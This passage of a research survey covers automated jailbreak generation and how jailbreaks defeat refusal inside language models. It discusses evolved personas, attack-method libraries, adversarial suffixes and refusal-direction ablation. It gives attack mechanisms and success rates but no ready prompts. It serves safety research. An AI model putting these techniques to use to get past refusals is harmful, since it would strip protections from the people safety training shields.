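WildTeaming, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, takes its strategies from a much larger group of people. It extracts jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots and combines them into new prompts, which developers can use to train safer models. Unlike PAIR, it does not revise a prompt after a failure, so it depends more on the variety of its material. It also collects tactics that a researcher writing instructions for an attacker model might never have thought of.

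### Evolving the persona

Persona modulation automates the best-known hand-written tactic, which is to have the model adopt a persona. Shah and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write jailbreaks around chosen personas and reported a 61% success rate on Claude 2.0. They did not use a search to improve the personas.

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started its search with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films rather than with jailbreaks. GPT-4o first removed names and background details from the descriptions, leaving only the personality. In each of 40 rounds, a language model blended five pairs of personas and rewrote, lengthened or shortened five others. The program placed each new persona in the system message, sent 200 harmful prompts, and kept the 35 personas that produced the fewest refusals.

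The original characters had almost no effect on GPT-4o. With the best of them, the model still refused 94% of requests on one standard test set, compared with 0.8% with the best evolved persona. But only 4.4% of replies with the evolved persona contained harmful content, compared with 3.7% without a persona, because GPT-4o deflected requests instead of refusing them. The search's score measured only refusals, so the search minimised those.

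The evolved persona was more useful in combination with other attacks. Rewriting the requests with persuasion techniques succeeded 54.6% of the time on GPT-4o, and adding the persona raised this to 71.2%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on GPT-4o-mini, this time scoring prompts by the share of harmful replies. On a second test set, the resulting persona succeeded 45.1% of the time alone, compared with 28.8% for the persona selected for low refusals. With persuasion added, however, it reached only 43.7%, while the low-refusal persona reached 53.3%. The choice of score therefore affects what kind of prompt a search produces, and the prompt that works best alone may not work best with other attacks.

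They also compared weak but varied seeds with strong but similar ones. From a pool of 65 personas, they chose four overlapping starting groups of 35: the most varied, the most similar, the most effective and the least effective. After 20 rounds, the similar group had improved little, while the least effective group had kept improving. The most varied group did slightly better than the most effective one. This fits GPTFuzzer's results, where templates that had always failed were good enough seeds as long as there were several.

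### Does the human seed still matter?

By 2025, programs could collect attack methods from published research. AutoRedTeamer uses one AI agent to build a library of attacks and another to choose among them. The first agent searches recent papers, scores each for novelty and likely effectiveness, and writes code for the promising methods. It also proposes new attacks that combine ideas from several papers. An attack is added to the library if it succeeds on at least 30% of a small test set. The agent added eight attacks to the four that the researchers had supplied.

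Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts of the library separately on Llama 3.1. The four supplied attacks, which they call human, succeeded on 75% of requests, the agent's eight on 78%, and all twelve together on 82%. The test set had 240 requests, so the three-point gap between the human attacks and the agent's is about seven requests, which could easily be luck.

The labels are also misleading. The "human" attacks include PAIR, in which a model writes the prompts, while the agent's contributions include methods it copied from papers by human researchers. The experiment mostly compares human ideas chosen by people with human ideas chosen by an agent, though it does show that an agent can collect them.

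Hand-written prompts were still useful against harder models. One of the four supplied attacks was a general-purpose jailbreak by an expert known as Pliny. Used alone, it succeeded on 14% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4% for PAIR, 5% for TAP and 28% for the full system.

A library of tricks is useful to a search program only if the program can combine them well. Bugnot and colleagues found that only 5–14% of the pairs they tested were worth combining, but they applied every pair without feedback or selection. A search needs only a few good combinations. If a program tried 20 of their 132 pairs at random, it would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one that helps if 5% of pairs do, and more than a 95% chance if 14% do. It would still have to compare the result with the best single trick. Fictional framing alone succeeded 47–70% of the time on their three models,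 while the twelve tricks averaged 7–15%. Assigning the model a role succeeded no more than 8% of the time, so a search that started from bare personas would have had much less to work with than one that started from stories.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies evolution to whole attack methods instead of prompts. The researchers turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs with a common format. A coding agent revises these programs, combines them or invents new ones, and keeps a new version only if it beats its predecessors on 50 harmful requests across four models. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One attack that disguises words as emoji went from 0.5% to 60.5% after the agent kept the disguise and rebuilt the rest. An attack's central idea can therefore remain useful after the attack stops working, as GPTFuzzer's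 failed templates had suggested three years earlier.

To choose which methods to combine, RedDarwin looks at how well their descendants have done. It draws a random score for each parent from the distribution

Beta(1 + Σ R, 1 + Σ (1 − R)),

where R is the success rate of each descendant. A parent with three descendants that succeeded 70%, 80% and 90% of the time gets an average score of 0.68, while an untested one gets 0.5 with much more variation, so it still has a chance. The parent's own success rate doesn't enter the formula. This rule could have saved template B in the soup example, which was weak but had a good idea to pass on. RedDarwin's combinations beat the better parent by 10.7 percentage points on average, in contrast to the mostly unhelpful pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested. The agent could reorganise the methods to fit together and revise the result when it failed.

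The strongest evolved methods also worked on new requests and new models. On three models the agent had not practised on, they averaged 64.6%, against 37.5% for the strongest original methods. When a coding agent could choose and adapt the methods with ten queries per request, it succeeded on all 50 test requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. By then, the best fixed hand-written templates were nearly useless on comparable models, so people's methods and ideas remained useful but their finished prompts did not.

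Ma and colleagues also removed the library, which is the most direct test in these studies of how much an attack depends on earlier methods. A coding agent running Kimi K3 attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 requests, with ten queries for each. It succeeded on 5 requests without a library, 10 with the 47 original methods, and 15 with the evolved methods added. The difference between 5 and 10 could be chance, but the difference between 5 and 15 probably isn't. On the first query, the agent did slightly worse with the original methods than with no library, so it seems to have needed feedback to use them well. A second agent, running Grok 4.6, went from 6 successes without a library to 10 with the full one.

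The original library contains both automated methods such as TAP and tactics that people devised by hand, so the test measures the value of several years of published research and can't isolate that of hand-written jailbreaks. RedDarwin's agent also invented ten attacks without assigned parents, which averaged 83.2% on the practice requests, well above the revised methods. But the agent could consult the whole library and the record of earlier attempts while inventing them.

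## Do generators that get no human prompts arrive at the same tricks?

Hand-written and generated prompts share many tricks, such as role-play, fictional settings and compliant openings, but most of the methods described so far took them from human prompts. The tricks may exploit real weaknesses in language models, or they may just be what people tried first and programs then copied. A generator with no exposure to jailbreaks can help to separate these explanations, because if it also produces fictional settings, it can't have copied them.

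It is hard to rule out that human jailbreaks influenced a generator. Researchers may supply them as seeds or instructions, or build a human idea into the goal, as GCG does by searching for text that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure". The attacker model's training data may also have included text about jailbreaks. Most of the methods below avoid only some of these influences.

### An attacker model from before ChatGPT

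In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model attack another, nine months before ChatGPT came out. Both were copies of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. A hand-written introduction turned one copy into a chatbot. The attacking copy received only the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote 500,000 questions. A classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive.

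The researchers then grouped the roughly 18,000 successful questions by wording. In one group, the questions were about what the chatbot would do if it could become invisible, steal anything and escape, or spend a day without rules or consequences. DAN and the prompts set in lawless worlds later used much the same idea of having the model imagine that the rules don't apply.

Next, the researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, and by then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

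The attacker had no ChatGPT jailbreaks to copy, but the result is only a partial match. Gopher had no refusal training, so the attacker had much less to overcome than a jailbreak does, and the harm was offensive language rather than forbidden information. Asking what someone would do if they were invisible is also an ordinary party game, which probably appeared many times in Gopher's training data. People still influenced the reward, because the classifier was trained on conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots.

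The attacker did more than repeat those workers, though. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases in its questions that most often led to offensive replies, and 35 of those phrases never appeared in what the workers had written. About 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the attacker's.

### Readable prompts from scratch

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also named their method AutoDAN, but unlike the other AutoDAN it doesn't start from a DAN prompt. It writes a suffix from nothing, one token at a time. Each token x should make an affirmative opening more likely and also read naturally, so the program scores it by

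w · log p(affirmative opening | text so far, x) + log p(x | text so far),

where w sets how much the jailbreak counts. Like GCG, the program uses gradients only to make a shortlist. After a word like "by", many tokens read naturally, so the program can choose the one that helps the attack most. In the middle of a word, often only one continuation makes sense, and fluency decides.

The suffixes written for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, well below the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts, and obtained answers to 88% of new requests. Some placed the request in an imaginary city of the future. Others called for an answer in Korean or in computer code, a particular format, or quotations from books. Zhu and colleagues point out that people use the same strategies, which fit Wei and colleagues' two explanations, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. The weaknesses these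 suffixes exploit are not peculiar to Vicuna, since they also got past GPT-4's refusals 29% of the time. GCG suffixes made on Vicuna alone never did.

This is better evidence for fictional settings than for personas, because the example that the researchers label role-play sets a scene without giving the model a character. It is not evidence for compliant openings, because the researchers built those into the goal. The demand for fluency may also explain some of the resemblance. People often add a setting, a language or a format to an instruction, so a program that imitates natural text will tend to do the same. Running the program with w set to zero and counting these features would show how many of them are due to the attack itself.

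Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained an attacker model to write readable suffixes. The attacker proposes tokens, a program keeps the sequences that best combine fluency with a high chance that the target model's reply will open affirmatively, and the attacker trains on those. After ten rounds against Vicuna, it succeeded on 33% of new requests with one try and 88% with ten. It learned, for example, to present a request as part of a lecture. The researchers say that such imitation of human prompts arose "without any human guidance".

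Some of these successes came from changing the question. In one case, the suffix turned a request for help with bullying into a request for help recognising it. The model's harmless answer counted as a success because it contained none of the refusal phrases on the researchers' list. An attacker that is rewarded when the model's reply opens agreeably can earn that reward by making the request more innocent, which may partly explain why respectable settings like lectures are common. With a stricter judge, the ten-try success rate fell to 73%.

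### Translating gibberish

GCG doesn't select for natural language, so the habits of fluent writing can't explain the suffixes it produces. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for meaning in the partly readable suffixes that an improved version of GCG generated.

One suffix for Llama 2 included a few words about explaining Scotland, and the model's replies promised to carry out the forbidden task and then explain Scotland. A suffix for Llama 3.1 mixed fragments about tone and format with a person's name, and the replies promised to follow the style and sometimes mentioned the person. The models evidently processed parts of the gibberish as instructions. These instructions resemble tricks that people use: an innocent second task, a prescribed format and perhaps a role.

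The researchers then had Llama 3.1 translate the gibberish. They told it that the suffix made a model comply, asked it to explain what the suffix meant, and had it rewrite the whole prompt as a normal paragraph. With up to ten tries per request, the translated prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across seven GPT and Claude models, compared with 42.6% for untranslated ones. Translation alone reached 61.8%. Joining two suffixes added 6.5 percentage points, and rewording the original request before translation added the other 13.5.

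It is less clear whether the tricks come from the suffix or from the translator. Li and colleagues told the translator to use its imagination, and a 2024 model's training data could easily have included some jailbreaks. But the suffix seems to matter, because with the same translator, average success on GPT-4o-mini ranged from 32.4% to 53.9% depending on which model the researchers used to make the suffixes.

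Li and colleagues also tested two of the translated instructions separately, by adding requests for a detached tone and for sarcasm to the template by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 60.5% to 73.5% of 200 requests, which is unlikely to be chance. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier jailbreak that used these styles, so the translator had at least not copied a well-known one. Giving the translator random strings with the same instructions would test more directly where these styles come from.

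*Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts* (2024) takes a similar approach, but trains AdvPrompter to convert nonsense suffixes into readable ones, using examples made for fourteen models.

### A program that builds its own list of strategies

In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) started an attacker model with no strategies and left it free to use any. A scoring model rates each of the target's replies. The program then compares pairs of attempts. When one scored higher, another model names and describes what changed, and the program stores this as a strategy along with the target's reply to the weaker attempt. If the target later gives a similar reply, the program suggests to the attacker the strategies that helped before.

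With Llama 3 as the attacker, the program collected 56 strategies and succeeded on 88.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight strategies chosen by people, reached 51.7%. One strategy the program added to its library combined an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users, a combination advertisers have long used.

The names in such a list are weak evidence of rediscovery. Two attempts can differ in many ways, and the describing model's account of which difference mattered is only a guess. If the model has already learned the usual names for jailbreak tricks, it will probably use them, which makes the list look more familiar than the prompts are.

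Liu and colleagues also added seven strategies from academic papers, including ciphers and pictures made of text characters. Adding them at the start raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 90.2%. Adding them after the program had gone 3,000 attempts without finding anything new raised it to 93.4%, and the library grew from 56 strategies to 70. Since the search had stalled, extra time probably doesn't explain the improvement. The library seems to have lacked useful ideas that people had already found.

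The result with a second attacker, Gemma, is harder to interpret. The paper reports that its success rate rose from 73.8% to 81.9% with the human strategies, but another table in the paper gives the starting rate as 83.8%, which would mean a small drop.

### Could the attackers be remembering?

The main objection is that a recent attacker model was trained on text about jailbreaks. Discussions of DAN have been on the web since December 2022, along with research papers that explain why such prompts work. When the model uses role-play, it may be reproducing the trick from its training data rather than discovering it. Starting with an empty strategy library doesn't rule this out, because the knowledge is in the model's weights.

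| Method | Human influence on the goal | Could the generator have read about ChatGPT jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Classifier trained on human attempts to provoke chatbots | No |
| GCG suffixes before translation | Affirmative opening | No, the optimiser has read nothing |
| AdvPrompter | Affirmative opening | Probably not |
| AutoDAN by Zhu and colleagues | Affirmative opening | Yes, through Vicuna |
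| Translated suffixes | Affirmative opening | Yes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Score for harmful replies | Yes |

AdvPrompter's attacker is less likely to have learned from human-written jailbreaks than the paper's date suggests. It started from the version of Llama 2 without chat training, and Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for that model's pretraining data, two months before ChatGPT's release. The case is more doubtful for Zhu and colleagues' program, which used Vicuna to judge the fluency of the suffixes it wrote. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may have included jailbreaks.

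The objection therefore applies least to Gopher's questions about life without consequences, the instructions buried in GCG's gibberish, and AdvPrompter's lectures. These results support the view that hypothetical settings, innocent contexts and demands about style exploit something in the models. In none of them did a program invent a full persona like DAN, with its own name, rules and penalties. The methods that found compliant openings did not do so independently, because the researchers had made those openings the goal.

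Recall can explain why an attacker tries a trick, but not why the trick works on the target. If an attacker tries twenty recalled tricks and fictional framing works best, that success still reveals a weakness in the target. However, the target's training data may also have included material about jailbreaks. If it contained many examples of chatbots obeying DAN, those examples could have helped create the weakness.

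### Why a trained attacker settles on one style

A trained attacker often ends up using one trick almost all the time, which can make that trick look more important than it is. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, investigated why. In each of 24 rounds, an attacker model wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. Its instructions described the task as an authorised safety evaluation but suggested no strategies. A judge gave each prompt a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training weighted it by

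A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If four of the 16 prompts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes prompts like the successes more likely and prompts like the failures less likely. The formula does not reward a prompt for being different from the others.

In the main run, the attacker went from succeeding on its first try for 1 of 26 test requests to succeeding for 25. The prompts for any one request also became more alike, with the average distance between their meanings, as measured by another model, falling by 45%. In the last four rounds, 83–88% of the attacker's prompts began with the same four words.

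Late in the run, prompts that used that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. Even a small advantage like this can let one style take over if training keeps compounding it. As a simplified example, suppose one style succeeds 60% of the time and all others 50%, and each round reproduces styles in proportion to their successes. The odds of the better style then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so a style that starts with 10% of the prompts has about 90% after 24 rounds.

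Tava found that the attacker's prompts became less varied even when the target didn't train, so the narrowing doesn't depend on the target learning to resist other prompts. With the target unchanged, the prompts lost half their variety after 12 rounds, compared with 11% when the target also trained, though the two runs ended at a similar level. Halving the attacker's learning rate slowed the narrowing but didn't stop it.

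In three earlier runs, hypothetical framing grew from 7–8% of the prompts at the start to between 41% and 74% at the end. The attacker, a Qwen model from 2024, could have learned this trick in training, but that doesn't explain the growth. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had seen the word "invisible" come to dominate prompts in a similar way, and they could preserve more variety by penalising the attacker more strongly for drifting from its starting point.

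This suggests that hypothetical framing exploits a real weakness in the target model, but the weakness could instead be in the judge. Tava used one judge and no human check, so the results don't show whether such prompts obtained more harmful answers or just more answers that the judge accepted. Each new set-up was also run only once, and two runs with the same set-up for the first two rounds had already diverged noticeably by the end of them. Tava didn't change the reward either, so the proposed cause fits the records but hasn't been tested directly.

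### How new is a new jailbreak?

Narrowing also makes it harder to tell whether a program has found many new attacks. In Tava's runs, prompts for the same request grew closer in meaning but still shared very few three-word phrases, so a count of distinct wordings would have shown almost no loss of variety. A thousand generated jailbreaks can therefore all be versions of one idea, and a trained attacker may produce one attack so often that others that work nearly as well are missed.

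*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) looks for novelty in the ideas instead of the wording. Its hypothesis is that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from older ones. The researchers extracted skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and compressed them into a smaller set of basic skills, which a language model described in words. They then tested whether a few of these could account for attacks that they had left out. In the usual form of this technique, each skill is a list of numbers v, and the aim is to approximate it as

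v ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ,

where the d's are the basic skills and most of the a's are zero. The researchers found that a few older skills explained the unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved as they included more skills.

We should expect some improvement even if the hypothesis is false, because adding items to such a list can't make the best available fit worse. Broad skills such as "set a fictional scene" will also fit almost anything, so it would be useful to test how well the same skills account for ordinary writing techniques unrelated to jailbreaks. The choice of sample also affects the result, because researchers read each other's papers and often set out to combine earlier attacks. Some programs are designed to do the same. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), for example, starts with a library of ways to rewrite a request, then refines them, combines them or looks for new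 ones when they fail. Recombination among published attacks is therefore good evidence of borrowing, but little evidence of what a generator would find if it had nothing to borrow.

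## Do the two kinds of prompt defeat refusal in the same way inside the model?

A hand-written role-play prompt and a string of gibberish from GCG can get the same answer from the same model. To find out whether they work in the same way, researchers have compared what happens inside models as they process each kind of prompt. This requires access to the weights, so almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The findings may not hold for the largest proprietary models.

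### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1). Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at the end of the prompt matter most here, because the model uses them to compute the first token of its reply.

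To find out how a model represents a property such as harmfulness, researchers often run it on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose each token has only two activations, and the averages are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). If a new request has activations x = (5, 5), its strength along this direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

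Measuring that strength can only show a correlation with what the model does next. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Steering adds the direction, which here would move an average harmless request from (1, 1) to (4, 5). Ablation removes it:

x′ = x − (u · x) u.

This turns (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6), which has a strength of zero along the direction. If the reply changes, the direction affects the reply. But that doesn't prove that any particular jailbreak works by changing the strength along that direction.

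### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones and calculated a direction at every layer for each template token between the user's message and the reply. They then tested these directions on other prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added.

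The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the refusal direction removed at every layer and token, they answered many. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, and it covers more models than any other experiment described here.

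Removing the direction also worked better than many prompts. The researchers made the change permanent by editing the weights, then ran a standard test of 159 harmful requests. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of them. On the unedited model, GCG reached 79.5% with a separate suffix for each request, and a set of hand-written jailbreaks reached 28.4%. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of the requests when given its default system message and 79.9% without it. The edited models did about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, but scored lower on a test of truthfulness.

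Arditi and colleagues studied how one machine-generated adversarial suffix affects this direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model they tested. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

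The researchers then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended mostly to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. The random suffixes did not have this effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain it. This part of the study is correlational, and the researchers measured only one suffix on one small model, so the result may not apply to other suffixes.

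Other work has found similar drops. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts made activations less similar to the refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. The features linked to refusal weakened when adversarial wording succeeded and changed little when it failed. The features linked to harm behaved differently in the two models tested.

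### Several directions, and a separate one for harm

Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't show that it is the only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for whole sets of such directions, called cones. Every direction in a cone has the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and tested what happened when they removed them. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Two jailbreaks could therefore both stop a model refusing while acting on different directions.

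Arditi and colleagues also weren't sure whether their direction represented refusal itself or something like harm or danger that leads to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 by comparing two places in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the reply.

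Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where the model made a mistake. When it answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were like those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the template were more like those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the template whether the model will refuse. The directions that the researchers extracted at the two positions had little in common. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

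Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two directions apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

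That result alone is ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer and the kind of word a refusal direction should produce. But adding the refusal direction to a dangerous request changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", so the direction seems to promote words of refusal even when they are wrong. This is causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak could therefore either hide the harm in a request or leave the harm visible and stop it from leading to a refusal.

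### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined where in a reply safety training has its effect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of such an opening by itself, the researchers made the version without safety training start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the same test on Gemma 7B cut it from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore learn to appear safe just by learning to start its replies differently.

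They next tested whether real safety training takes this shortcut. They gave the chat model and the pretrained model the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and compared their predictions for each next token. The difference at position k is

D_k = Σ p_chat(w) · log [ p_chat(w) / p_base(w) ],

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. D_k is zero if the models make identical predictions. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have done.

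Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and they think it follows from how developers train models. People who write example replies don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

This explains why hand-written prompts and GCG could both succeed by aiming for an affirmative opening, since safety training has done little to stop what comes next. Wei and colleagues had inferred this from the replies of models they couldn't inspect. Qi and colleagues measured it by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves, which raised the success rate from near zero to more than 50%. Shallow alignment may also explain why plain requests sometimes succeed at high temperatures, since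 a randomly chosen first word can lead away from the usual refusal.

The measurement of D_k is correlational, but Qi and colleagues also changed how deep the training went. They trained a model on replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, and it became harder to attack with supplied openings, adversarial suffixes or random sampling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar link for another training method. With that method, training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 almost three times as strongly, and the models resisted supplied openings better. How far safety training reaches into a reply therefore seems to affect how vulnerable a model is, although Qi and colleagues' main measurements come from two 7-billion-parameter models.

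A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that this internal signal of harm gets clearer as the answer goes on. Researchers can read the signal most easily if they insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

But strengthening the signal doesn't necessarily bring back appropriate refusals. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of supplied openings on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a monitor that read the model's activations flagged every harmful request and no harmless ones. Adding the harm direction to the activations restored refusal for 71–83% of harmful requests at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless ones.

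### How suffixes capture attention

GCG optimises its suffixes to produce an affirmative opening, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* shows, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, that they do more than that. The researchers took 1,000 successful GCG attacks and stopped the template tokens before the reply from attending to the suffix. Almost all the attacks failed. If the suffixes worked only by producing an affirmative opening, supplying that opening should have made them unnecessary. But when the researchers supplied one and blocked the same connection, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

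In the reverse experiment, the researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These two causal experiments show that most of a suffix's effect passes through a few tokens just before the reply.

To compare suffixes with other text, the researchers calculated how much each part of a prompt contributes to what attention writes at the last of those tokens. If a is the total and s is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's score is

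(s · a) / (a · a).

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so if a suffix scores 0.8, the request can have little influence. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of text compared, including a hand-written instruction to begin affirmatively and cooperate. In some layers, a successful suffix accounted for nearly all of the total.

However, GCG and hand-written prompts may differ only in degree. When the researchers started GCG from hand-written jailbreaks, the search began with text that already captured some attention, and the resulting suffixes usually worked on more requests. The hand-written text in these comparisons was also short and came after the request, so a page-long persona may affect attention differently.

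Suffixes that captured more attention tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation held even among attempts that the model refused, so it doesn't just reflect whether an attack succeeded. Changing GCG's loss to reward attention to the suffix raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Capturing more attention therefore seems to make a suffix more universal, though the gain on Qwen was small.

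### Suffixes that carry an instruction

A suffix that takes over the model's attention may also act as an instruction about how to answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested whether a suffix could break refusal by carrying a harmless instruction about style. They took 1,000 ordinary requests and made two harmless sets of answers, one in verse and one in numbered points. For each set, they optimised a suffix to make a model answer in that style.

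They then added the suffixes to 520 harmful requests. On Llama 2 7B, the numbered-points suffix succeeded 67.8% of the time and the verse suffix never did. On Mistral 7B, which has weaker safety training, the numbered-points suffix succeeded 88.3% of the time and the verse suffix 66.8%. A suffix optimised only for a harmless format can therefore cause harmful answers, but on a model with stronger safety training, whether it does depends on the format.

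To see why, the researchers compared the model's final activations for the combined request and suffix with its activations for each alone. The suffixes in this test were made of freely adjustable numbers instead of real tokens, so nobody could type them into a chat window. With the verse suffix on Llama 2, the combined activations closely matched those for the request alone (a correlation of 0.95). With the numbered-points suffix, they were closer to those for the suffix alone (0.78). The researchers conclude that some suffixes represent features strong enough to dominate the response.

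Shallow alignment may also explain the difference. A model can easily refuse in verse, but refusals rarely take the form of numbered steps. A demand for steps may therefore work much like a demand for an affirmative opening. Optimising a suffix to produce numbered refusals would help test this, because it would keep the format without encouraging the model to comply.

The researchers also optimised suffixes on harmful answers and added them to ordinary requests. Some suffixes changed the style of the reply. One produced bullet points, another made the model repeat itself, and a third produced text related to basic programming. Other suffixes had no effect that the researchers could identify. Li and colleagues had found similar traces of style instructions in GCG suffixes, and people who write jailbreaks by hand often dictate a format too. Part of a suffix that looks like gibberish can therefore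 act like an instruction a person might have written.

### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared hand-written and generated prompts directly. They collected 25 types of jailbreak, including AIM, other personas, style rules and GCG suffixes, and tested them with 352 harmful requests on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each successful type, they took the average activations for the requests with the jailbreak and subtracted the average for the same requests without it, calling the difference a jailbreak vector.

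The vectors were fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers subtracted each vector from the activations during jailbreaks that had worked, including jailbreaks of other types, and added it to the activations during plain harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded after subtraction and the percentage of plain requests that succeeded after addition.

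| Source of the vector | Subtracted, Vicuna 13B | Subtracted, Qwen 1.5 14B | Added, Vicuna 13B | Added, Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 3.9 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 87.1 |
| Compliant opening | 2.7 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 85.7 |
| Rules against refusing | 0.4 | 0.0 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 92.9 |
| Random vector | 66.2 | 61.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

A vector from GCG's gibberish could therefore undo hand-written jailbreaks, and vice versa. This is causal evidence that the two kinds of prompt have something in common inside these models, but they may share only their effect on refusal. If two prompts weaken refusal in different ways, both vectors will still point away from refusal, and subtracting either one will push the model back towards it.

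Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making requests seem less harmful to the model. Most of the successful types weakened the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt, but the types that weakened it most weren't the most successful. On Qwen, the Evil Confidant persona succeeded 96.9% of the time even though it weakened the signal relatively little. The researchers note that this evidence is only correlational.

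In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about shared mechanisms. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at a prompt's last token whether the attack would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods included in their training data, and more than 80% of the time on three of the models.

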